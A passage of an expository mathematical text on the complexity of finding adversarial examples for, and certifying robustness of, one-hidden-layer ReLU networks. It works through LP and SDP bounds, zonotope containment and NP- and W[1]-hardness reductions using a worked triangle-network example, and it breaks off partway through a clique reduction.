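
The rows of A come from the helping units and the rows of B from the opposing ones, each being wᵢ times |aᵢ|/2.

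Whether a unit helps or opposes the attack depends on the class of x*. In the triangle network all six output weights are −1, so every unit helps when x* has class +1 and opposes when x* has class −1.

It is useful to merge units before splitting them into helping and opposing ones. Since max(0, −t) = max(0, t) − t, units that switch on or off along the same crease combine into a single unit plus a linear term, and a helping unit may cancel against an opposing one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) uses this grouping to check in polynomial time whether a depth-2 network is convex, which is true exactly when the total weight at every crease is non-negative. In the triangle network, merging leaves three helping units.

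### Opposing units only: a linear program

Without helping units, the attacker has to make O(z) as small as possible. Give each unit an extra variable sᵢ and solve

minimize Σᵢ |aᵢ|sᵢ subject to sᵢ ≥ 0, sᵢ ≥ tᵢ(z) and −δ ≤ zⱼ ≤ δ.

Minimizing lowers each sᵢ to the larger of 0 and tᵢ(z), which is the unit's output. The linear program therefore finds M(δ) exactly, so γ = 1. Its dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, gives a short proof of robustness whenever the network is robust.

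In the triangle network, for example, the point x* = (1, 0, −1) has score 3/2 − 4 = −5/2, so its class is −1 and all the units oppose the attack. The attacker must shrink the gap between the largest and smallest coordinates, which is half the bracket, from 2 to 3/4. The smallest change that does this moves each end inwards by 5/8, to (3/8, 0, −3/8), where the score is 0 and the class is +1. The robust radius is therefore 5/8.

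The inputs of class +1 form a convex set in this network. Finding the nearest point of a convex set from outside is easy, but an attack that starts inside the set has to find the nearest point outside it, which may lie in any direction.

### Helping units only: still hard to solve exactly

With helping units only, g is convex. Its maximum over the cube is at a corner, because moving one coordinate at a time to the better end of its range never lowers a convex function. But there are 2ⁿ corners, and g can be higher at one corner than at all its neighbours without reaching its maximum there. The linear program doesn't help either, because maximizing the variables sᵢ would make them grow without bound.

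The triangle network is one of a family that shows the difficulty. Take any graph and the score

f(z) = c − Σ |zᵢ − zⱼ|, summed over the edges, with c > 0,

attacked at 0. At a corner of the cube of radius r, an edge contributes 2r if its endpoints have opposite signs and nothing otherwise. The sum is therefore at most 2r times the maximum cut, and the robust radius is c divided by twice the maximum cut. (The triangle has a maximum cut of 2, which gives 1.5/4 = 3/8 again.)

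An algorithm with radius factor γ thus approximates the maximum cut within a factor of about γ. Alon and Naor used the same edge matrix in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality* (2006) to prove a hardness result for matrix norms. They cite Håstad's theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 16/17 of the maximum cut unless P = NP. For networks, this rules out every radius factor below 17/16. The relaxed task is therefore NP-hard at γ = 1.01, even when every unit helps the attack and no unit has a bias.

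### Helping units only: a constant factor without biases

Suppose that every tᵢ is zero at x*, as it is for a network without biases attacked at x* = 0. Write pᵢ = |aᵢ|wᵢ, and let P be the sum of the pᵢ. Then

H(z) = ½(Σᵢ |pᵢ·z| + P·z).

Replacing z with −z leaves the first sum unchanged and flips the sign of P·z. Since the cube contains both z and −z, we can replace P·z with |P·z| without changing the maximum. The attacker therefore has to maximize ½‖Az‖₁ over the cube, where A is the matrix with rows p₁, p₂, … and one extra row P.

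The maximum of ‖Az‖₁ over the cube of radius 1 is the ∞→1 norm of A, written ‖A‖∞→₁. The robust radius is therefore

ρ = 2|f(x*)| / ‖A‖∞→₁.

An absolute value |t| is the larger of t and −t, so the norm is also the maximum of

Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼsᵢzⱼ over all sᵢ and zⱼ equal to 1 or −1.

Every term multiplies an sᵢ by a zⱼ, so Grothendieck's inequality applies to the SDP that replaces each sᵢ with a unit vector uᵢ and each zⱼ with a unit vector vⱼ. The inequality bounds the SDP's value by K times the norm, where K is the same for matrices of every size. The exact value of K is unknown, but it lies between 1.676 and π/(2 ln(1 + √2)) ≈ 1.782, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

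An attack also needs actual signs, which Alon and Naor extract from the vectors. One way is to draw a random direction ζ and let sᵢ and zⱼ be the signs of ⟨uᵢ, ζ⟩ and ⟨vⱼ, ζ⟩. The average of sᵢzⱼ is then (2/π)·arcsin⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩, which is within a constant factor of ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩. But because A has entries of both signs, large positive and negative terms may nearly cancel in the sum, and small relative errors in them can then exceed the total.

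Their best algorithm avoids this with an idea from Krivine's proof of the inequality. Before rounding, it replaces the vectors with new unit vectors u′ᵢ and v′ⱼ such that

⟨u′ᵢ, v′ⱼ⟩ = sin(κ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩), where κ = ln(1 + √2).

The arcsine now undoes the sine, so the average of sᵢzⱼ is exactly (2κ/π)⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩, where 2κ/π is about 0.561. Every term shrinks by this factor, so the sum does too, however much its terms cancel.

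Such vectors exist because sin(κt) is a power series in t, and every power of an inner product is an inner product of higher-dimensional vectors. The construction puts the minus signs of the series' negative terms into the u′ᵢ only. This works because every product pairs a u with a v, which is not the case in a general quadratic form.

Because H(tz) = tH(z) for t ≥ 0, a perturbation that achieves 56.1 percent of the optimum achieves the full optimum when scaled up by 1.782. Any radius factor above 1.782 is therefore achievable for these networks, whatever their size. Khot and O'Donnell (2009) give a reason not to expect a much smaller factor. They use the matrices behind the lower bound of 1.676 to prove a hardness result for the ∞→1 norm. The result assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven statement about a special kind of label cover.

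For the triangle network, the SDP replaces each coordinate with a vector of length r. The bracket becomes the perimeter of a triangle inscribed in a circle of radius r, which is at most 3√3·r (about 5.2r), while the bracket's true maximum is 4r. The SDP therefore certifies robustness up to √3/6 (about 0.289). This is better than the 1/4 obtained by bounding each absolute value separately, but below the true limit of 3/8.

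Few real inputs meet the condition that every tᵢ is zero at x*. Usually some helping units are already active there, so H(0) is positive. If H(0) is 10 and the maximum is 15, a guarantee of 56.1 percent ensures only 8.4, less than the attacker has without changing the input. In this case Awasthi and colleagues still get a degree-2 problem by introducing the signs sᵢ, but it has a restriction that polynomial problems do not. The sᵢ must stay between −1 and 1, even though z may leave its cube by a factor γ.

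### The Euclidean counterpart

With a Euclidean budget the constant is smaller. Keep the assumption that every tᵢ is zero at x*, and fix the signs s. The largest value of s·Az over ‖z‖₂ ≤ δ is δ‖Aᵀs‖₂, so the attacker has to maximize

‖Aᵀs‖₂² = sᵀ(AAᵀ)s over all sign vectors s.

This quadratic form is never negative. For such forms, Nesterov proved that rounding by the signs of ⟨uᵢ, ζ⟩ achieves at least 2/π of the SDP value on average. Alon and Naor give a short proof by showing that π/2 times this average equals the SDP value plus a remainder, which cannot be negative because it is an average of values of the same quadratic form. They also construct forms for which the ratio of the SDP value to the true maximum comes arbitrarily close to π/2.

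The form is the square of the quantity the attacker needs, so the radius factor is the square root of π/2, about 1.25. Given the signs s, the attack moves the input in the direction Aᵀs. For the triangle network, the SDP value of the squared bracket is 9r² and the true maximum is 8r², so the SDP certifies a Euclidean radius of 0.5, while the robust radius is 0.53.

### Both kinds of unit

Three units are enough to show what changes when helping and opposing units meet. With a single input x, Froese and colleagues (2026) use the function

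8·max(0, x + 1/8) − 16·max(0, x) + 8·max(0, x − 1/8).

The spike rises from 0 at x = −1/8 to 1 at x = 0, returns to 0 at x = 1/8, and is 0 everywhere else. If an attacker's g contains such a spike far from the starting point x*, g is flat around x*, and its gradient there cannot be used to locate the spike.

Enlarging a perturbation can also ruin it. If g is convex, then

g(tz) − g(0) ≥ t·(g(z) − g(0)) for every t ≥ 1,

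so an attacker who is moving in a good direction loses nothing by going further. Beyond the spike, the gain is gone. An approximation of H is not enough either. If H reaches 100 where O is 99, a point with 56 percent of that H may still have a large O. Awasthi and colleagues do apply an SDP to the mixed case, but their guarantee depends on properties of the SDP solution that nobody can read off the network in advance.

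An exact method does follow directly from the split, with a running time that is exponential only in the number of helping units. Let there be h of them. For each set S of helping units, replace the units in S with their linear functions tᵢ and the other helping units with zero:

g_S(z) = −yc + Σ_{i in S} |aᵢ|tᵢ(z) − O(z).

This function is concave, and a linear program like the one for opposing units finds its maximum over the cube. For every z, g_S(z) is at most g(z), because tᵢ ≤ max(0, tᵢ) and 0 ≤ max(0, tᵢ). The two are equal when S is the set of helping units active at z. Hence

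M(δ) = the largest of the 2ʰ maxima of the functions g_S.

The linear programs need no constraints to make S match the units that are active, since a wrong guess only gives too low a value. Opposing units increase the size of each program but not the number of programs. Going through all activation patterns can take 2ᵏ programs, because k counts units of both signs. Froese and colleagues (2024) bound their enumeration for a related question by 2ᵏ⁺¹.

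Helping units that cannot switch within the budget do not count towards h. If |tᵢ(0)| ≥ δ‖wᵢ‖₁, unit i cannot switch, so it is linear on the whole cube. The method is practical only when few helping units can switch. In a network with 1,024 units, if half of them help and all of those can switch, the method needs 2⁵¹² linear programs.

### The same problem as a question about two shapes

For networks without biases, the split has a geometric form, which Froese and colleagues described in 2024. Take x* = 0 and c = 0, so that g = H − O. Write pᵢ for |aᵢ|wᵢ when unit i helps, and qⱼ for |aⱼ|wⱼ when unit j opposes. Each vector defines a line segment from the origin to its tip. Adding one point from each helping segment, in every possible way, gives the set

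Z⁺ = { Σᵢ λᵢpᵢ : every λᵢ between 0 and 1 }.

A sum of line segments like this is a zonotope. The opposing units define Z⁻ in the same way. The claim is that g(z) > 0 for some z exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻.

To prove it, note that max(0, pᵢ·z) is the largest value of λᵢpᵢ·z for λᵢ between 0 and 1. Adding up over the units, H(z) is the largest value of v·z over all v in Z⁺, and O(z) is the largest value over Z⁻. If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, the first maximum can never exceed the second, so g is never positive. Suppose instead that some point v of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻. Since Z⁻ is convex, closed and bounded, a hyperplane separates it from v. In other words, there is a vector z such that v·z is larger than u·z for every u in Z⁻. Then H(z) ≥ v·z > O(z), and g(z) > 0. ∎

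The vector z perpendicular to the hyperplane is the attack. It can be arbitrarily short, because g(tz) = tg(z) for t ≥ 0.

For example, let the opposing vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose zonotope is the unit square [0, 1]². Let the helping vectors be (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), whose zonotope is a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.8, 0.2), (1.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6). Both helping segments lie inside the square, so neither unit could produce a positive g alone. But the parallelogram's far corner, (1.2, 0.8), lies to the right of the square. The vertical line at 1.1 separates that corner from the square, and the direction perpendicular to the line is z = (1, 0), which gives H = 1.2, O = 1 and g = 0.2. If the second helping vector shrinks to (0.2, 0.6), the far corner moves to (1, 0.8), the parallelogram fits inside the square, and no attack exists at any distance.

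The same argument gives the robust radius when the score at x* is not zero. An attack within δ then needs H(z) − O(z) > |c|. Scaling z up to the full budget shows that such a z exists exactly when H(z) − O(z) > (|c|/δ)·‖z‖∞ for some z. Geometrically, this means that some point of Z⁺ is farther than |c|/δ from Z⁻, where distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. So the robust radius is |c| divided by the largest distance from a point of Z⁺ to Z⁻. In the example the corner sticks out by 0.2, so a score of 0.1 at x* gives a radius of 0.5. The triangle network has no opposing units, so Z⁻ is the origin. Z⁺ is a hexagon with a corner at (2, 0, −2), at distance 4, so the radius is 1.5/4, which is again 3/8.

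The 2ʰ linear programs also have a geometric interpretation. Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻ if all its corners do, and testing one corner takes one linear program. Every corner of Z⁺ is the sum of the pᵢ over some set S of helping units, so there are at most 2ʰ corners to test.

Removing the biases requires one more input, τ. Each hidden bias bᵢ becomes bᵢτ, and the output constant c becomes c|τ|, which takes two extra units. At τ = 1 the new network equals the old one, but at negative τ its output may be positive even if the old network's never is. Froese and colleagues (2026) show that the new network has the same output at (x, τ) and (−x, −τ) if Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) = 0 for every x. The three-unit spike has this property, so they can build hard networks from spikes and then remove the biases.

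Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problem* that questions about zonotopes also arise in robotics, control and signal processing. Deciding whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-complete, so translating the network's problem into one about zonotopes does not make it easier in general. But the translation makes low-dimensional cases easier to understand. In the plane, for example, a zonotope with h segments has at most 2h corners to test, rather than 2ʰ.

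## Why exact search and certification are hard

Solving 2ʰ linear programs, where h is the number of helping units, finds the best attack exactly, but the time grows exponentially with h. Unless P = NP, every exact method takes more than polynomial time on some networks, even when each hidden unit only compares two inputs. Random noise in the weights does not remove the difficulty.

### Why the search is in NP

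The set S of hidden units that are active at an adversarial example is a short proof that one exists, because a linear program finds the best perturbation with that activation pattern. Its constraints include tᵢ(z) ≥ 0 for the units in S and tᵢ(z) ≤ 0 for the others. These inequalities need not be strict, because a unit with tᵢ(z) = 0 outputs 0 whether or not it is in S.

For a depth-2 network, the proof can be even shorter, listing only the active helping units. Because g_S never exceeds g, a wrong list cannot make a robust network look vulnerable.

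The same idea works at any depth. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, points out that it is the simplest case of a theorem Sontag proved in 1985. The theorem concerns statements built from linear inequalities, logical connectives and the quantifiers "there is" and "for all" over real numbers. Sontag showed that the complexity of such statements depends on how often the two quantifiers alternate. Bollig translates ReLU networks into this language in polynomial time. A hidden unit with pre-activation t and output s becomes "t ≤ 0 and s = 0, or t > 0 and s = t". The search for an attack has a single "there is", which puts it in NP, and robustness has a single "for all", which puts it in coNP. Each further alternation moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

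### From a graph to a network

Deciding whether a graph has a cut with at least K edges, the yes-or-no version of the maximum cut problem, is one of the 21 problems that Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. It becomes a question about attacks if we set the constant in the graph version of the triangle network to 2K − 1 and attack the network at 0 with budget 1. The robust radius is then 2K − 1 divided by twice the maximum cut, which is below 1 exactly when the graph has a cut with at least K edges.

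An attack need not be at a corner of the cube, but it still contains such a cut. Let z be an adversarial perturbation. For each number t between −1 and 1, let S_t be the set of vertices with zᵢ > t. An edge between i and j leads out of S_t exactly when t lies between zᵢ and zⱼ, so |zᵢ − zⱼ| measures how long the edge does so as t runs from −1 to 1. Adding up over the edges gives

Σ |zᵢ − zⱼ| = ∫ cut(S_t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1,

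where cut(S_t) is the number of edges that lead out of S_t. The left side exceeds 2K − 1 and the interval has length 2, so some S_t cuts more than K − 1/2 edges, and therefore at least K. ∎

As t increases, S_t changes at most n times, so the cut is quick to recover from the attack. For the triangle, K = 2 gives a network with robust radius 3/4, which an attacker with budget 1 can defeat. With K = 3, the radius is 5/4 and the network is robust against this budget, because no cut contains all three edges. Certifying robustness here means proving that a graph has no large cut. Finding adversarial examples is therefore NP-complete, and certifying that none exist is coNP-complete.

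Every unit in this network helps the attack, and an efficient algorithm still comes close to the optimum. Goemans and Williamson's method, published in 1995, assigns a unit vector uᵢ to each vertex and solves the SDP

maximize Σ (1 − ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩)/2, summed over the edges.

The optimum V of the semidefinite relaxation is at least the maximum cut. A random hyperplane through the origin splits the vectors into two groups, separating two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π. This probability is at least 0.878 times (1 − cos θ)/2, the amount an edge between them contributes to V, so the average cut has at least 0.878·V edges. This gives a radius factor of about 1.14 for the network, compared with 1.782 for networks with general weights, no biases and helping units only.

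In the triangle network with constant 3/2, the best vectors lie at 120° to each other and V is 9/4. Since the bracket is at most 2rV, the SDP certifies robustness up to radius 1/3. The SDP for general weights certifies it only up to 0.289, and the true radius is 0.375. The improvement comes from the fact that the maximum is at a corner of the cube, where |zᵢ − zⱼ| equals the quadratic (zᵢ − zⱼ)²/(2r).

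### One hidden layer, one output, any input region

Earlier hardness proofs needed more complicated networks or specifications. In 2017, Katz and colleagues encoded 3SAT using one hidden layer and inputs between 0 and 1. (3SAT asks whether a set of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or".) But with n inputs they needed at least n + 1 outputs, so that the specification could force the inputs to behave like truth values. In 2018, Weng and colleagues used only one output but let the number of hidden layers grow. Sälzer and Lange, in work from 2021 extended in 2022, repaired errors in the 2017 proof and showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough. In their version of the question, each instance specifies its own valid inputs and outputs.

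In 2024, Froese and colleagues proved that it is coNP-hard to decide whether a depth-2 network with one output stays at or below a threshold on a whole set of inputs, even when the threshold and the set are fixed in advance. This holds for any threshold and any set that contains an open set, however small or oddly shaped.

Their proof gives the edges of a graph weights that may be negative, and asks whether some cut has positive total weight. The attacker's function is now

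g(z) = Σ wᵢⱼ|zᵢ − zⱼ|, summed over the edges.

An edge of positive weight produces two helping units, and an edge of negative weight produces two opposing ones. Since g is no longer convex, its maximum need not be at a corner, but the threshold argument still works. The value g(z) is the integral over t of the weight of the cut around S_t, so if g(z) is positive, the cut around some S_t has positive weight. Conversely, if the cut around S has positive weight, raising the coordinates in S by any ε > 0 makes g positive.

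To show that finding a positive cut is hard, they start from the densest cut problem: can one split the vertices so that more than a fraction a/b of all pairs across the split are edges? Up to a common factor, they give every edge the weight b − a and every missing edge the weight −a. If e of the p pairs across a split are edges, the split has weight

(b − a)e − a(p − e) = be − ap,

which is positive exactly when e/p > a/b.

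For the path 1–2–3–4 and the fraction 2/3, the three edges get weight 1 and the three missing edges get weight −2. Splitting the vertices into {1, 3} and {2, 4} puts all three edges and one missing edge across the split, for a total weight of 1. So the perturbation (ε, 0, ε, 0) gives g = ε, and an attack exists. If the fraction is 3/4, missing edges have weight −3 and the same split has weight 0. No other split has a larger weight, so the network is robust.

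Because g(tz) = tg(z) for positive t, these networks have attacks at every distance from 0 or at none, so neither a small budget nor a different norm makes the exact problem easier. Biases can move the starting point from 0 to any other point, including one inside the given set of inputs. The proof also does not require the starting score of 0 used in this construction. With whole-number weights, a positive cut makes g at least 2δ somewhere in the cube of radius δ, so one can set the starting score to δ without changing the answer. The robust radius is then either at most δ/2 or infinite, so the task stays hard even if the radius only has to be correct within some fixed factor γ. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2025), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, also note that their results rule out constant-factor approximations of the network's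 maximum.

A hardness result this strong for these networks already followed from Kulmburg and Althoff's 2021 proof that zonotope containment is coNP-hard, as Froese and colleagues acknowledge. The proof with cuts is more direct and uses only hidden units that compare two inputs.

### Finding robust weights

Training adds a choice before the "for all", because the question becomes whether some weights keep the class the same for all perturbations within δ. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that this question is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even with a single training input, whereas attacking a given network is only NP-complete. If the levels of the hierarchy differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find robust weights, even if it can call a perfect attack in a single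 step. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this is one reason attackers keep breaking new defenses.

Their proof takes a formula with two groups of variables and encodes the first group in the weights and the second in the inputs. The network changes its class when the formula is true, so the weights are robust when no assignment to the second group makes the formula true. The construction uses many layers and restricts the adjustable weights to 0 and 1. Some restriction is necessary, because setting all output weights to zero makes any network constant and therefore robust. In practice, a network must also be accurate, which rules out that solution, but the theorem does not include accuracy as a requirement.

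Marro and Lombardi also describe a defense that avoids the problem. Before classifying an input, it runs an exact attack with budget δ and flags the input if the attack succeeds. If someone has moved x to an adversarial example x′ within δ, then x is also an adversarial example for x′, so the defense flags x′. Each check solves an NP-hard problem. An attacker with a larger budget needs a point that has the wrong class and is itself robust within δ, and deciding whether one exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The defender's problem is therefore easier than the attacker's, but the defender has to solve it for every input.

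### Hardness survives noise in the weights

Hardness proofs use handmade networks, with weights of exactly 1 and −1 and units exactly at their thresholds. Perhaps a little noise would make the problems easy on such networks. Noise has this effect on the simplex method for linear programs, which takes exponential time on some contrived inputs. Spielman and Teng proved in 2004 that its expected running time becomes polynomial when slight random noise is added to any input.

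In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) studies networks chosen by an adversary and then perturbed by independent Gaussian noise on every weight and bias. The noisy values are clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded to finitely many digits, so that an exact answer makes sense on a computer. Unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-complete problems efficiently, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy versions of every network the adversary might choose.

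The network encodes a 3SAT formula with m clauses. Its inputs xᵢ range from 0 to 1, which is a cube of radius 1/2 around x* = (1/2, …, 1/2). A literal is a variable or its negation, and its value ℓ is xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ respectively. Each clause gets four hidden units:

- for each of its three literals, the unit max(0, ℓ − 1/2) with output weight 2/3
- one unit max(0, L − 1/3) with output weight −1, where L is the average of the three values ℓ.

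At a corner of the cube every ℓ is 0 or 1. If j literals of a clause are true, its first three units contribute j/3 in total. For j ≥ 1 the fourth unit subtracts (j − 1)/3, which leaves 1/3. For j = 0 all four units output 0. The network therefore outputs one third of the number of satisfied clauses.

Inputs between the corners might do better, for instance by making a variable half true, but they never do. Round each xᵢ to 0 or 1, with 1/2 going to 1. If a clause is false after rounding, all its ℓ were at most 1/2, so its first three units output 0 and its contribution was at most 0. For every other clause, note that (2/3)·max(0, ℓ − 1/2) ≤ ℓ/3 whenever ℓ is between 0 and 1. The first three units thus contribute at most L, and the whole clause at most L − max(0, L − 1/3), which never exceeds 1/3. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and

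the maximum of g over the cube = (m − unsat)/3,

where unsat is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. ∎

(Soltanalian's own proof sums over all clauses at once. The argument for single clauses gives the same result.)

Even without noise, the formula implies that an exact verifier can decide 3SAT with m clauses by checking whether the maximum of a network with 4m hidden units is m/3 or at most (m − 1)/3. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, 3SAT with m clauses takes time exponential in m in the worst case. Exact verification then takes worst-case time exponential in the number of hidden units, and the enumeration with 2ʰ linear programs is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

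Second, robust training is hard even with one hidden layer. The first group of variables becomes adjustable bits in the hidden biases rather than inputs to the network, and the decision threshold is set just below m/3. Choosing bits that make the network robust is then the same two-level problem that Marro and Lombardi encoded with many layers.

When the answer depends on a single clause, noise in the weights can change it, because the margin is fixed while the errors from all the weights add up as the network grows. Soltanalian avoids this by starting from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum of g is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 3m/10 for the other kind. A threshold of 19m/60, halfway between these values, leaves a margin of at least m/60 on each side,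 which grows in proportion to m.

Changing a hidden weight or bias by ε changes the output by at most 2ε anywhere in the cube, because inputs are at most 1 and output weights at most 2. Changing an output weight has a smaller effect. These multipliers of ε sum to at most 23m over all weights and biases, of which there are at most 14m + 4. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has an average size of about 0.8σ, so at the theorem's noise level, σ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), the expected total shift in the output is at most about 0.009m. This is little more than half the margin of about 0.017m.

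The total is a sum of many independent terms, so it is rarely far from its average. Soltanalian shows that, for a formula with m clauses, noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Repeating a short formula with fresh variables until it has at least 64 clauses brings this probability below 0.0004. The noise level does not depend on the size of the network.

Suppose some exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on all these noisy networks. We could then solve the hard 3SAT problem by building the network, adding the noise, and running the verifier for at most 100 times its expected time. This fails only if the noise changed the answer, the verifier ran out of time, or the computer's approximation of Gaussian noise was too inaccurate. The last two each have probability at most 1/100, so the procedure is right far more than two thirds of the time. BPP, the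 class of problems that randomized polynomial-time algorithms can solve this reliably, would therefore contain all of NP. Most complexity theorists consider that about as unlikely as P = NP.

The verifier in this argument has to be correct on every noisy network. Only its running time is averaged, over the noise rather than over networks. Soltanalian notes that the maximum cut network leads to a similar result, since it also has hard instances with a margin that grows with the graph. Noise therefore does not make exact verification easy, even when every unit helps the attack.

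Experiments suggest that the answers stay correct under much more noise than the theorem allows. Soltanalian built a block from all eight possible clauses on three variables, so that every assignment violates exactly one clause, and compared it with a satisfiable formula of the same size. At σ = 0.042, about 86 times the noise level in the theorem, one block gave the correct answer 69.5 percent of the time, and 128 independent blocks together gave it 99.1 percent of the time. At σ = 0.063, the noise shifted the maximum systematically, and adding blocks no longer brought the success rate close to 100 percent. When only one clause was violated among all 128 blocks, the noise level at which the theoretical bound guaranteed the answer half the time fell from about 0.001 to less than 0.00001. These experiments tested whether the answers stay correct, not how long verification takes, and the separate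 blocks are easy to solve one at a time.

Verification is even harder if the verifier must allow for every possible value of uncertain weights. A hardware fault, for instance, may change stored weights unpredictably. Wurm asks whether some weights within given intervals and some allowed input together produce a forbidden output. Unknown weights multiply unknown values, so the conditions are polynomial rather than linear and Sontag's theorem no longer applies. Wurm proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is not known to be in NP. The result holds even if each unit outputs its weighted sum without a ReLU, and even if the intervals shrink as the network grows. The proof requires some stored weights to be used on two connections, as in convolutional networks. It is not known whether the result holds when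 each weight is used only once.

### What this leaves open for trained networks

Soltanalian's theorem shows that weights without exact coincidences are not enough to make verification easy, so their absence cannot by itself explain why exact verifiers succeed on trained networks. Soltanalian lists other possible explanations: a small number of inputs, few units that can switch within the budget, special architectures, and margins that result from training. Nothing suggests that training produces a network like the 3SAT one, in which all 3m literal units are exactly at their thresholds at x* and the budget lets every input cover its whole range.

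Exact verification takes polynomial time on average, whatever network the opponent chose, if the budget δ is small enough relative to the noise. Suppose each hidden bias has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Unit i can switch only if |tᵢ(0)| < δ‖wᵢ‖₁, which has probability at most 0.8·δ‖wᵢ‖₁/σ. Only helping units that can switch add to the enumeration, so the expected number of linear programs is at most e raised to the sum of these probabilities, and the polynomial bound holds when δ keeps that sum bounded. This does not contradict the theorem, in which δ is 1/2 and σ is about 0.0005. With that σ and a thousand helping units with ‖wᵢ‖₁ = 2, keeping the sum below 10 requires δ to be at most about 0.000003, which is too small to be of practical interest.

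Marro and Lombardi measured how hard exact search is on small trained networks. They trained nine networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and nine on small color photographs (CIFAR10), each with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For roughly 2,250 images per dataset, they compared the nearest adversarial example found by seven fast attacks with the true nearest one, computed by the solver MIPVerify. Together, the attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.1 percent for digits and 2.2 percent for photographs. The computation took about 45,000 core-hours, or around one core-hour per image for each network.

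Fast attacks thus come close to the optimum on these networks, but the comparison leaves out the cases that the exact solver could not finish, about 12 percent for digits and 16 percent for photographs. The fast attacks may do worse on those cases, and there is no way to tell without the exact answers.

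## Low input dimension: enumeration and its limits

Soltanalian lists low input dimension as one possible reason exact verifiers succeed. This reason is sound for networks with one hidden layer, because finding the best attack takes polynomial time when the input dimension is fixed. But the degree of the polynomial grows with the dimension, and under a standard assumption no algorithm can avoid this growth.

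In this setting, d (rather than n) usually denotes the number of inputs, and n (rather than k) denotes the number of hidden units. The letter k then denotes the size of a clique.

### One linear program per cell

Hidden unit i switches on or off at the hyperplane tᵢ(z) = 0, which is a point if d = 1, a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. The n hyperplanes cut the space of perturbations into cells. No unit switches inside a cell, so the attacker's function g is a linear function plus a constant there. For each cell, a linear program finds the maximum of g over the part within the budget, and the largest of these maxima is M(δ).

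There are 2ⁿ conceivable activation patterns, but in low dimension most of them occur nowhere. Take lines in the plane. The nth line crosses the earlier ones in at most n − 1 points, which divide it into at most n pieces, and each piece splits one cell in two. So n lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) cells. The same argument, repeated dimension by dimension, gives at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

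cells in d dimensions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For fixed d this is of order nᵈ. One can list the cells by adding the hyperplanes one at a time and testing with a linear program which cells the new one splits. The total time is nᵈ times a polynomial in N, the number of bits needed to write down the network.

If S is the set of helping units active in a cell, the linear program for g_S already accounts for the opposing units, so it is enough to enumerate the cells of the helping units. With h helping units, this reduces the number of linear programs from 2ʰ in the general method to order hᵈ.

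Suppose an image classifier has 1,024 hidden units, half of them helping, and the attacker may change only three particular pixels. The other pixels are constants, so d = 3, and there are at most about 22 million cells. With ten pixels, the bound rises to about 3 × 10²⁰.

### The six cells of the triangle network

The six hidden units of the triangle network switch between active and inactive on three planes: z₁ = z₂, z₂ = z₃ and z₁ = z₃. These planes cut space into six cells, one for each ordering of the coordinates. Three planes can make eight cells, but here the other two would require z₁ > z₂ > z₃ > z₁ or the reverse, which is impossible.

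In the cell z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃, the linear program with budget r returns 4r − 3/2. The other five cells give the same value with the coordinates renamed, which confirms the robust radius of 3/8.

The corresponding network for a complete graph with d vertices has d! cells. For d = 10, it has 45 hyperplanes and 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) conceivable patterns, but only about 3.6 million cells. Enumerating the cells is still more work than necessary, because all the units help and checking the cube's 1,024 corners is enough.

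### Fixed-parameter tractability

Checking every corner takes 2ᵈ evaluations of the network, however many hidden units it has. The running time has the form ρ(d)·Nᶜ, where ρ can be any function and c does not depend on d. A problem with such an algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d. The running time of cell enumeration does not have this form, because d is in the exponent of n. With ten inputs and 1,000 hidden units, 2ᵈ·n is about a million and nᵈ is 10³⁰.

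Under an ℓ∞ budget, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for networks with only helping units, and solvable in polynomial time in any dimension for networks with only opposing units. In 2025, Froese and colleagues posed as an open problem, in terms of zonotopes, whether it is also fixed-parameter tractable for networks with both kinds. It almost certainly is not, because Froese and colleagues showed in 2026 that this case is W[1]-hard.

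W[1] is a class of problems, some of which most complexity theorists believe are not fixed-parameter tractable. The standard example is the clique problem with parameter k, which asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] translates into it in fixed-parameter time, with the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one.

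A proof of W[1]-hardness has to fit a graph of any size into a network whose number of inputs depends only on k. The usual NP-hardness proofs do not do this. The maximum cut network has one input per vertex and the 3SAT network has one input per variable, so d grows with the instance.

### From cliques to networks

The proof starts from Multicolored Clique, a variant of Clique. Every vertex has one of k colours, and the question is whether some clique contains exactly one vertex of each colour. Each vertex v also has a whole-number label ωᵥ. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a vertex by its label.

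The building block is the three-unit spike, now with an adjustable half-width w:

spike_w(t) = (max(0, t + w) − 2·max(0, t) + max(0, t − w))/w.

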